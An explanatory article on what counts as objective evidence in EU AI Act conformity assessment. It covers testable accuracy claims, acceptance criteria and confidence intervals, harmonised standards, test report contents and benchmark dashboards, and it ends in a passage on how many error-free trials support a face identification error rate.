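# Evidence in AI conformity assessment: test results, logs and unsupported claims

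## What conformity assessment is and who has to be convinced

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, system or process meets specified requirements. Manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices have long done this before selling in the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extended conformity assessment to artificial intelligence. The Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems, which either form a safety-relevant part of a regulated product or have a use listed in its Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people for credit.

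Most of the work falls to the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Before the first sale, it must show that the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the information given to deployers, the organisations that use the system in their own work.

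A provider of a program that ranks job applicants could write in its file that the system "has been thoroughly tested" and performs reliably. Or it could name the test, describe the 5,000 applications it used and how it chose them, and state the error rate it had decided in advance to accept and the rate it measured. The program may be the same in both cases, but a reader of the first file can only decide whether to believe the provider, while a reader of the second can rerun the test or ask why the sample holds so few applicants over sixty.

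Both files contain a claim, which is a statement that a system has a property, such as an error rate below a stated level in a stated use. Only the file with the test contains objective evidence for the claim, meaning records, measurements or observations that someone other than the claimant can check. Many real files also describe process controls, which are organisational measures such as a review or a procedure. These are easily mistaken for evidence of how the system behaves because they leave records too. Signed minutes of a bias review are objective evidence that the review took place, but they are evidence of the system's error rate for women or older applicants only if the measurements are attached.

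### The duty to demonstrate

Article 11 of the Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation "in such a way as to demonstrate" that its system meets the Section 2 requirements. The documentation must also give authorities and outside assessors the information they need to judge compliance, "in a clear and comprehensive form". Annex IV lists its minimum contents. The current wording of Article 11 comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

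That wording puts the burden of showing conformity on the provider. On a plain reading, a file that contains only assurances falls short of Article 11 however well the system works, so an authority does not first have to prove that the system is inaccurate. Article 16 also requires the provider to demonstrate conformity whenever a national authority makes a reasoned request.

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger firms that the law calls small mid-caps, may supply the Annex IV elements on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. These firms must still demonstrate conformity. A test result on the form could do that, but a general assurance in its place would seem insufficient.

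Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure, such as an error rate for a hiring tool or a face recognition system. A provider therefore has to decide what level is appropriate and show that the system reaches it. Who judges both depends on the kind of system.

### Who reads the evidence before sale

Article 43 sets the assessment routes. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, assessing its own system without an outside body. Those points cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The provider therefore has to convince only its own staff before sale, though an outsider may read the file later.

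The default is stricter for the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, which are remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (two kinds of official technical criteria, explained below). Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before sale.

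AI in a regulated product is assessed under that product's own procedure. For example, the manufacturer of a medical device that contains a diagnostic model goes through the assessment required by medical device law. That assessment then also covers the AI Act's Section 2 requirements and the manufacturer's quality management system. If a system falls under both one of these product laws and Annex III, the product procedure applies.

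Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the requirements of those laws. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. The same paragraph of Article 43 provides that classification as high-risk does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure. The two provisions are a little hard to reconcile. The most natural reading is that the manufacturer keeps the option but must follow AI standards as well as product standards. A manufacturer with no AI standard to follow would then need a notified body.

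The amendment also changed which products take this route. It moved machinery to a separate list (Section B of Annex I), to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the products that stayed, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that particular AI Act duties can be limited. A manufacturer planning its evidence today therefore does not yet have the final list of what it must show.

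In a few cases the Commission is responsible for the assessment. Its AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system is high-risk and needs third-party assessment, the AI Office oversees the assessment, the Commission entrusts the testing to notified bodies, and the provider pays. These will probably be mostly biometric systems, because the exceptions exclude regulated products built on a company's own model.

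Notified bodies also have to qualify. The amendment introduced codes for the product laws, biometric uses and types of technology that a body is competent to cover. AI agents fall under a code for emerging technologies. Bodies already notified under the product laws may assess AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, if the checks behind their existing notification covered certain AI Act criteria for assessors. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

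### Who may read it later

Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that check products already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. They may ask for the file at any time after sale. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through these authorities when their mandate requires it.

Another company may also need the provider's evidence. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes the provider and has to demonstrate compliance for a system that someone else built. The European Union now requires the original provider, where relevant, to hand over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system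 is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

Objective evidence is still necessary under internal control because of these later readers. An inspector may open the file two years after the test, when the engineers who ran it have left and the model has been updated several times. The inspector will learn very little from a sentence that satisfied a colleague who watched the test.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

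European product law relies on technical standards to spell out what open-ended words like "appropriate" require. According to the European Ombudsman, the Union's "New Approach" has limited legislation to essential requirements since 1985 and left the technical detail to standards. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes the same division for AI, in which the Act sets the requirements for high-risk systems and technical standards define concrete ways to meet them.

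A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. CEN and CENELEC, two of the recognised European standardisation organisations, draft the standards for AI through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Commission staff attend its meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft the standards. If the Commission finds that a finished standard reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the Union's gazette.

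That citation creates the presumption of conformity. ai-act-law.eu's copy of *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* states that systems that conform to a cited standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Section 2 requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity. The Ombudsman describes manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant", which is rather too strong because an authority can still rebut the presumption.

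A provider that relies on the presumption still needs evidence. The presumption applies to a system that conforms to the standard, and the provider has to be able to show that its system does. If a standard prescribes a test method for logging, for example, the provider still needs the record of the test. It no longer has to argue that its method was a sensible reading of a vague legal term, only that it followed the method.

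Each cited AI standard will carry an annex that maps legal requirements to clauses of the standard, and the presumption of conformity does not cover requirements missing from that annex. International standards do not bring the presumption by themselves. The European Commission considers that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, a popular standard for AI management systems, do not match the quality management system the Act requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not shift the burden of proof under the Act.

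The Commission may also adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it issues itself by implementing act. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page, meeting these specifications gives the same presumption. For cybersecurity, providers can also use the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which covers products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements.

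The method may not suit everything the AI Act protects. The journal article *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that harmonised standards and the CE mark, the sign of conformity on European products, had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on how to measure the load a lift cable bears, but the acceptable difference in rejection rates between two groups of applicants is partly a legal and moral question. A committee that writes a number into a standard would be answering that question for everyone who relies on the presumption.

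### Where the standards stand in December 2026

One standard in the set, EN 18286:2026 on the provider's quality management system, has been cited in the Official Journal (its contents are covered under risk management). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

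CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17, on quality management. It is not entirely clear that the presumption of conformity covers that article, because Article 40(1) applies it to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment added a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for both sections, so the legislators probably take it to cover Article 17, but they did not change the wording of Article 40(1). Either way, quality management is process control, so a provider that follows EN 18286 to the letter still has to show by some other means how often its system is wrong.

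The other standards in the set were unfinished at the last full count. The table compares the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards with the projects listed in July 2026 in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The quality management entry includes the October citation.

| Area requested | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
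| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, computer vision only | In development |
| Robustness | None listed | – |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
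| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published; cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The gaps for accuracy and robustness may be smaller than they look, since the data sheet covers only major projects and JTC 21 had 35 standards in development. Some drafts may also have advanced since July. Still, EN 18286 appears to be the only standard cited as of early December. If so, a provider of a biometric system could not yet take the internal control route, because there is no full set of standards to apply, and a provider of a hiring tool has no official method for showing that its rankings are accurate.

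To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft can skip the usual formal vote if it gets a positive result at the enquiry stage, when national members and stakeholders comment on it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry go into the next version, which JTC 21 starts work on as soon as the first is published. Providers may therefore build their tests around a first edition whose known defects are already being corrected.

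The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission would do some of its checking earlier, assessing every requested standard for eligibility before the enquiry. This ought to reduce the risk that a finished standard fails to gain citation. In a separate criticism of the process, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

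### When the duties apply, and why they are late

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The European Union gave its reasons for the delay in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law. Standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, and member states were late in setting up their national authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. Providers therefore had no agreed standard for their evidence, and some countries had no authority yet to assess it. Together, these delays made compliance cost more than the legislators had expected, so much more that they no longer considered the original date justified. The lack of standards and authorities was real,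 although critics of the Act have often described the delay as relief for industry and cost is among the stated reasons.

The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, this exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company that sells its first applicant-ranking program in November 2027 could go on selling the same design to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but some older systems in public offices will have two more years.

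Article 113 sets the new dates and does not postpone them further if standards and guidance are late, although the recitals call on the Commission to have both ready in time. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and Article 11 applies even without them. If no standard on accuracy has been cited by 2 December 2027, a provider will have to choose its own test and acceptance criterion (the result, fixed before testing, that a system must reach to pass) and defend both to whoever examines the file.

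## From a stated property to a test report

A provider can test a claim only if some possible result would show it to be wrong. No result could disprove "the system is accurate and robust", because the provider can decide afterwards that whatever it measured counts as accurate. Adding a number does not always help. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app claimed to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as high without finding a single case.

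Suppose 5,000 people apply for jobs and 1,000 of them are qualified. A screening tool that rejected everyone would be right about the 4,000 unqualified applicants, so its statistical accuracy (correct answers divided by all answers) would be 80%. The AI Act uses the word "accuracy" more broadly. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, the Commission's request for harmonised standards describes accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. The provider of a hiring tool therefore has to find a measure on which a tool that rejects everyone would fail.

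### The six parts of a testable claim

A claim that someone else can test has six parts: the version of the system, its intended purpose, the population and conditions, the metric (the quantity to measure), the acceptance criterion and a statement of uncertainty. The AI Act does not set out this list, but most of the parts have some basis in its text.

Recruitment screening is a useful example because it is a high-risk use and runs in stages. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study written with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes five stages. A program extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers that it can compare, scores each applicant against the job and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. A qualified applicant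 can drop out at any of the automated stages. For instance, if the program misreads a two-column CV and loses five years of work experience, that person will rank too low even if the scoring method is perfect.

The claim in the table therefore covers everything from the uploaded file to the shortlist. Its figures are illustrative.

| Part | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| System version | "Our screening system" | Version 3.2, with the supplier's language model release of 4 March 2027 and a shortlist cut-off of 70 points |
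| Intended purpose | "supports recruitment" | Selects applications for office jobs, which a recruiter then reads |
| Population and conditions | "for all kinds of candidates" | Applications in German or English, as PDF or Word files, to employers in Germany and Austria |
| Metric | "accurately" | Miss rate (the share of qualified applicants left off the shortlist) and the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified, with two recruiters judging independently who is qualified |
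| Acceptance criterion | "finds the best people" | Miss rate below 10%, and at least 60% of shortlisted applicants qualified |
| Uncertainty | "reliably" | The whole 95% confidence interval has to lie within each limit |

The version has to include components the provider did not build. Many screening tools rely on another company's language model, and that company may replace the model while the hiring product keeps its name. Punzi and colleagues warn that providers may struggle to get the technical information they need from such suppliers, but a provider can at least record which release it tested. The version also has to include the cut-off score, because raising it from 70 points to 80 would leave more qualified people off the shortlist even with the same model.

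The criterion contains two limits because either would be easy to meet alone. A tool that shortlisted everyone would miss no qualified applicants, and a tool that shortlisted only the three most obvious candidates would almost never include an unqualified one. Recall is the share of qualified applicants that the tool shortlists, and precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified. Many developers combine the two into one number, the F1-score, which can hide large differences between tools. A tool with 92% recall and 60% precision has an F1-score of 0.73, and so does a tool with 60% recall and 92% precision, although the first misses 8% of qualified applicants and the second misses 40%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting such metrics separately, so that readers can see which errors the provider was prepared to accept.

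A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for chance variation in the sample. At the 95% level, the method produces intervals that contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Suppose the tool leaves 80 of the 1,000 qualified applicants off the shortlist. Its miss rate is 8%, the interval runs from about 6.5% to 9.8%, and the tool meets the first limit. If it leaves off 90, the miss rate is 9%, but the interval reaches almost 11% and the tool fails. A provider that had not fixed the rule beforehand could compare 9% with the 10% limit and declare a pass.

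An average over all applicants is not enough, because Annex IV of the Act calls for the degree of accuracy for specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider of a hiring tool should therefore repeat the claim for groups such as women and applicants over sixty. Combinations of groups are harder to test, because a test set can contain the right proportions of women and of people over sixty and still include hardly any women over sixty. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe this problem in medical data, where balancing a test set for several characteristics at once requires either a very large dataset or some compromise.

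The word "robust" needs its own claim. Article 15(4), reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article does not specify which ones a provider has to test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. For the hiring tool, the provider could start with page layout. It could convert 500 test CVs from one column to two, run both sets and require that the shortlisting decision change for no more than 2% of applicants.

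### What the Act requires before, during and after the test

Three provisions make this a legal requirement. Article 9(8), on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the intended purpose. The order matters because a provider that sets its threshold after measuring can always choose one that the system meets.

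The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". The term could simply mean a limit on a rate, such as a miss rate below 10%. On a stricter reading, the provider must also state how confident it must be that the true rate is within the limit. The wording seems to allow both readings, and a provider that includes a confidence interval in its criterion satisfies either.

According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, point 2(g) requires the technical documentation to describe the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. The documentation must also contain the test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. Test logs record what happened during the test, and the logs that a system makes automatically in later use are a separate requirement. On its natural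 reading, "all" means that a provider that runs a test four times and fails the first three cannot file only the fourth report.

Point 2(g) does not mention the thresholds or the date the provider set them. The thresholds should be in the file anyway, because point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system, and testing under Article 9 is part of that system. The date is easier to overlook, but without it an inspector cannot tell whether the provider chose a threshold before or after seeing the results. A provider can avoid this problem by signing and dating a short test plan before the test and storing it in a system that records later edits.

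Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. An employer that buys the hiring tool would therefore see the miss rate of 8% even without access to the technical file. It could have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications to check whether the figure holds for its own applicants. The article does not expressly require the provider to declare the acceptance criterion or the confidence interval, though an employer would find both useful.

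### Who chooses the threshold

Since the Act gives no figures, the provider chooses them. Harmonised standards are unlikely to change this much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect them to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to leave the acceptable level to providers and, ultimately, enforcement authorities. Standards bodies tend to avoid hard moral questions, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across such different uses. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing them for this purpose.

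One objection is that providers will choose tests they can pass. The seller of a hiring tool could permit a miss rate of 30%, test on neatly formatted graduate CVs and publish an average that conceals poor results for older applicants. The seller would still have a metric, a threshold set in advance and a signed report. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that the open wording allows misguided choices that cause harm.

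The provider has to defend its choice of metrics and thresholds. Article 9(8) requires thresholds appropriate to the intended purpose, and point 4 of Annex IV requires the provider to describe why its metrics suit the system. A market surveillance authority can reject a 30% miss rate as inappropriate, but would find it much harder to reject "performs reliably", which contains no specific claim. Competition may also help, because customers can compare declared accuracy levels if rival sellers use the same metric.

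This reply is only partly convincing. Under internal control, the quality of the threshold depends on the provider's diligence until someone complains or an authority happens to check. The Act does ensure that a weak threshold stays on record under somebody's signature.

Comparing the system with the procedure it replaces gives both sides a firmer basis for their arguments. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector in a hospital. If it replaces check-ups by dermatologists, it should perform better than they do, but a lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to general practitioners. The provider of the hiring tool could have recruiters screen the same 5,000 applications under normal time pressure and count how many qualified people they miss. If they miss 6%, a limit of 10% needs a good explanation. The comparison does not settle whether the tool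 has to match the average recruiter or the best one.

### How many checks are tests

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, tried to turn all the high-risk duties into concrete checks. They grouped the duties into eleven requirements. Seven follow the principles in ethics guidelines from an expert group that advised the Commission, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then divided the eleven into 48 sub-requirements and attached 66 checks, drawing on standards, audit manuals and research papers.

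Each check is either a process control or a test of how the system behaves. The tables list 53 controls and 13 tests.

| Requirement | Tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 0 | 7 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 5 | 2 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 | 8 |
| Transparency | 2 | 6 |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 2 |
| Accountability | 0 | 5 |
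| Quality management | 0 | 4 |
| Risk management | 1 | 8 |
| Technical documentation | 1 | 4 |
| Record-keeping | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 53 |

The proportion is less alarming than it looks, because nobody can measure a quality policy in a laboratory and one accuracy test may take more work than ten document checks. Buscemi and colleagues also regard controls and tests as complementary and do not present their list as exhaustive. But some of the controls could have been tests. For example, one requires the assessor to confirm that a human operator can take over the system at any time. The provider could instead ask twenty operators to take over during normal work and record how many succeed and how long they take.

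The wording of the tests is a bigger weakness. Several cover whether a test took place but not its result. The red teaming check covers whether the provider has testers attack the system to find its weak points, and the fairness check covers whether the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups. A provider could answer yes to both after terrible results. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist has a similar gap, because one of its yes/no items covers whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports.

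The only check under the accuracy sub-requirement concerns calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. In the hiring example, a tool that gave every applicant a 20% chance of being qualified would be perfectly calibrated, because 1,000 of the 5,000 are qualified, but it would be useless for ranking them. Performance metrics appear under technical documentation, where one check requires evidence that the reader can trace to requirements and risks. An assessor using the list would need to insist on error rates there.

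Buscemi and colleagues applied their list to a system at the vehicle manufacturer Scania that monitors a vehicle's internal communication network and uses machine learning to detect cyberattacks. The engineers evaluated baseline models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with synthetic examples, including manipulated messages of the protocol that synchronises clocks across the network. A human verifies detections with low confidence.

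The published table gives no measured results for any of this. Its entry on validation evidence requires a detection rate, the delay under heavy traffic and performance under noise, but contains no values, and many other entries are instructions for future work. These gaps are understandable because the project was still running. The case shows that the list can organise evidence for a real system, but not that the system detects attacks. To judge that, a reader would need to know how many attacks the engineers injected, what share the system detected, how many false alarms it raised per hour of driving and what limits the team had set for each.

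### What a usable test report contains

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories. A report under this standard identifies the tested item unambiguously, describes the method and any departure from it, and makes clear that the results relate only to the items tested. The AI Act does not oblige providers to follow the standard, but the same reporting practices suit software, because two versions with the same name can behave differently.

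In its non-binding guide to conformity assessment, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes technical documentation as a "set of documented evidence". It treats the CE marking as an indicator of conformity and expressly not as a test. Under the internal control steps reproduced in the guide, the provider must also verify that the design and development process is consistent with the documentation. Doing this properly requires a report detailed enough to compare with what the engineers did. A separate AESIA guide covers what the technical documentation should contain and how long to keep it.

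In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit so the agency can evaluate whether devices with AI functions are safe and effective. The guidance is still a draft, labelled "Not for implementation", and its recommendations are non-binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made finishing the guidance a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers will ask about their validation data, though the final text may differ.

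The table combines the Act's requirements with ordinary laboratory practice. The last column gives the closest basis in the Act, and a dash marks items that the Act does not name.

| Item in the report | What a reader can verify | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, settings and outside components | That the provider tested the system it sells | Annex IV, 1(a) and 1(c) |
| Intended purpose and the stages tested | That the test concerns the actual use | Annex IV, 1(a) |
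| Source, dates, selection and make-up of the test data | Whether the data resemble the people the system will assess | Annex IV, 2(g) |
| Overlap between test data and training data | Whether the system had seen the answers before | – |
| Who decided the correct answers, and how | What "correct" means in the results | – |
| Metrics, with formulas and reasons | Whether the measure fits the task, and whether the sums are right | Annex IV, 2(g) and 4 |
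| Acceptance criteria and the date they were set | That the provider did not fit the limit to the result | Article 9(8) |
| Procedure, test software and settings | Whether a second run gives the same result | Annex IV, 2(g) |
| Results as counts, overall and by group | The error rates, and any group with worse results | Annex IV, 3 |
| Confidence intervals and the method behind them | Whether the result could be luck | – |
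| Departures from the plan, and failed or repeated runs | Whether the provider selected its best attempt | Annex IV, 2(g), for "all" reports |
| Test logs with individual outputs | That the totals follow from what the system did | Annex IV, 2(g) |
| Date and signature | Who answers for the test, and that it preceded the sale | Annex IV, 2(g) |

Checking for overlap between test and training data takes more than a search for duplicate files. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss melanoma datasets that contain several photographs of the same patient. Splitting such data by photograph can put one patient in both sets, so splitting by patient better shows how the system will perform on new people. The same problem arises with job applicants, because one person may send nearly identical CVs to several employers. If some of those CVs are in the training data and another is in the test data,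 the result will probably overstate the tool's performance on new applicants.

Counts are more useful than percentages alone. A reader can recalculate the miss rate and its confidence interval from "80 of 1,000 qualified applicants missed", but cannot tell from "92% recall" whether the sample contained 1,000 qualified applicants or 25. An inspector who also has the individual outputs can pick twenty rejected applicants, read their CVs and judge whether the recruiters' verdicts were sensible. Job applications are personal data, so the provider may have to remove names and restrict access, but it should not have to delete the link between an application and its result.

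### Tools that generate test evidence

Some developers have begun to automate parts of this work for large language models. In COMPL-AI, ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI interpret the Act as eighteen technical requirements and link twelve of them to public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard built on COMPL-AI's requirements for use at the French bank BNP Paribas. A reviewer selects a model, runs the benchmarks in a browser and gets a score for each requirement.

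VERA's main strength is that a reader can trace a score to its source. At an earlier review meeting, someone asked which benchmarks had produced a score of 0.50 for AI disclosure, and answering meant searching a 209-line log for the ten relevant responses. In VERA, the reviewer can open the score and see the benchmarks and a model response. Every exported document also identifies the run that produced it, so the figures in it stay linked to the test they came from.

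Quériaux and colleagues tested whether the dashboard helps. Ten participants answered six factual questions about an evaluation using the raw files, then six similar ones using the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. The typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant. Because everyone used the raw files first, practice may explain part of the gain. Nine of the ten were also AI researchers, not the compliance staff for whom the bank built the tool. Participants did better with the raw files on one type of question, counting which benchmarks had run. Overall, the study suggests that a good display helps technical readers find facts in test results.

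The scores need more caution. Quériaux and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on five of the twelve measurable requirements. All four scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness because the normal test could not run on that setup and the software substituted a simpler check. All four scored 0.728 for privacy because that test scans a collection of synthetic bank documents and never queries the model. These two scores carry 40% of the weight in VERA's headline figure, the Trust Factor, and contribute about 35 points to totals between 58.9 and 67.0. More than half of each model's Trust Factor therefore comes from scores that do not distinguish the models.

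VERA marks the substituted robustness check in its detailed table. Quériaux and colleagues added the marking after a reviewer mistook a substitute score for a real measurement. They also explain both constants, call the scores technical proxies, and describe the limits between VERA's colour bands as policy choices, which the Act does not prescribe. A provider that copied only the headline figure into its technical documentation would omit these qualifications.

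Even a flawless benchmark run would supply only some of the claim's six parts. VERA records the model, the metric and the run, and it calculates confidence intervals, although most of the published intervals have zero width. It does not record the intended purpose or the population. Its benchmarks include exam questions, programming problems and prompts designed to provoke toxic text, but they do not measure how often a hiring tool overlooks a qualified applicant. The provider of such a tool could use the results to choose a language model, but would still have to test the finished product on job applications.

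Six of COMPL-AI's eighteen requirements have no benchmark. Two are explainability and corrigibility (roughly, whether people can correct a system or switch it off), for which Quériaux and colleagues see no agreed technical definition. VERA sends both to named reviewers, who assess them against a written rubric. For environmental impact, it records the electricity used in the evaluation (0.0169 kWh for one of the models) but not in training. Staff fill in declarations for the other three, and VERA labels these as attestations so that nobody mistakes them for measurements.

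Buscemi and colleagues, by contrast, list two tests for explainability. These check whether the system provides explanations using recognised techniques, such as highlighting the parts of an input that influenced the output. The tests can show that an explanation exists, but not that it is correct or that a recruiter understands it.

If a property has no accepted test, a provider can often replace it with a narrower property that has one. For explainability, it could show recruiters the tool's explanations for 100 low scores and require that they identify the actual reason in at least 80. For corrigibility, it could have operators halt the ranking in 50 trials and require it to stop within ten seconds every time. The provider should then claim only the narrower property and leave the words "explainable" and "corrigible" out of the file.

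## How much a test result proves

How much a test result proves depends mostly on how many cases the provider tested and how it chose them. A ranking tool that fails to stop on 5% of attempts will still stop every time in a test of 50 trials about 8% of the time. Fifty trials without a failure are therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 10%, but rather weak evidence against one of 5%.

Face identification is a convenient example because its errors are easy to count and several police forces publish theirs. In each search, the system compares one face from a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of wanted people, and returns either the best match or nothing. A false match occurs when it matches a passer-by who is not on the list to somebody who is. Suppose a provider claims that this happens in at most 0.1% of searches. That figure is realistic. The National Physical Laboratory's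 *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of police software by a British measurement institute, cites College of Policing guidance that the rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations.

The claim also has to state the size of the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory expects a list ten times as long to produce about ten times as many false matches, so a system with a rate of 0.1% on 2,000 photographs would have a rate of about 1% on 20,000. The rate also depends on what counts as a false match. The laboratory and the provider in the example measure it only on people who are not on the list. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) also counts searches in which the right person is on the list but the system returns someone else.

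### A test without errors

If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, each search has a 99.9% chance of producing no false match. The chance that n independent searches produce none is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The provider needs enough searches to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

The provider therefore needs 2,995 searches with no false matches for 95% confidence. This means that a system with a false match rate at or above the limit would produce such a result at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. The 5% is all on one side because only a rate that is too high would make the claim false. With a two-sided 95% interval, like the one in the hiring example, the provider would need about 3,700 searches.

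Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a presentation at the US standards institute NIST, works through the same 0.1% example using the rule of three. After N independent trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/N, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 error-free searches. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), and the approximation is good from about 30 trials upwards.

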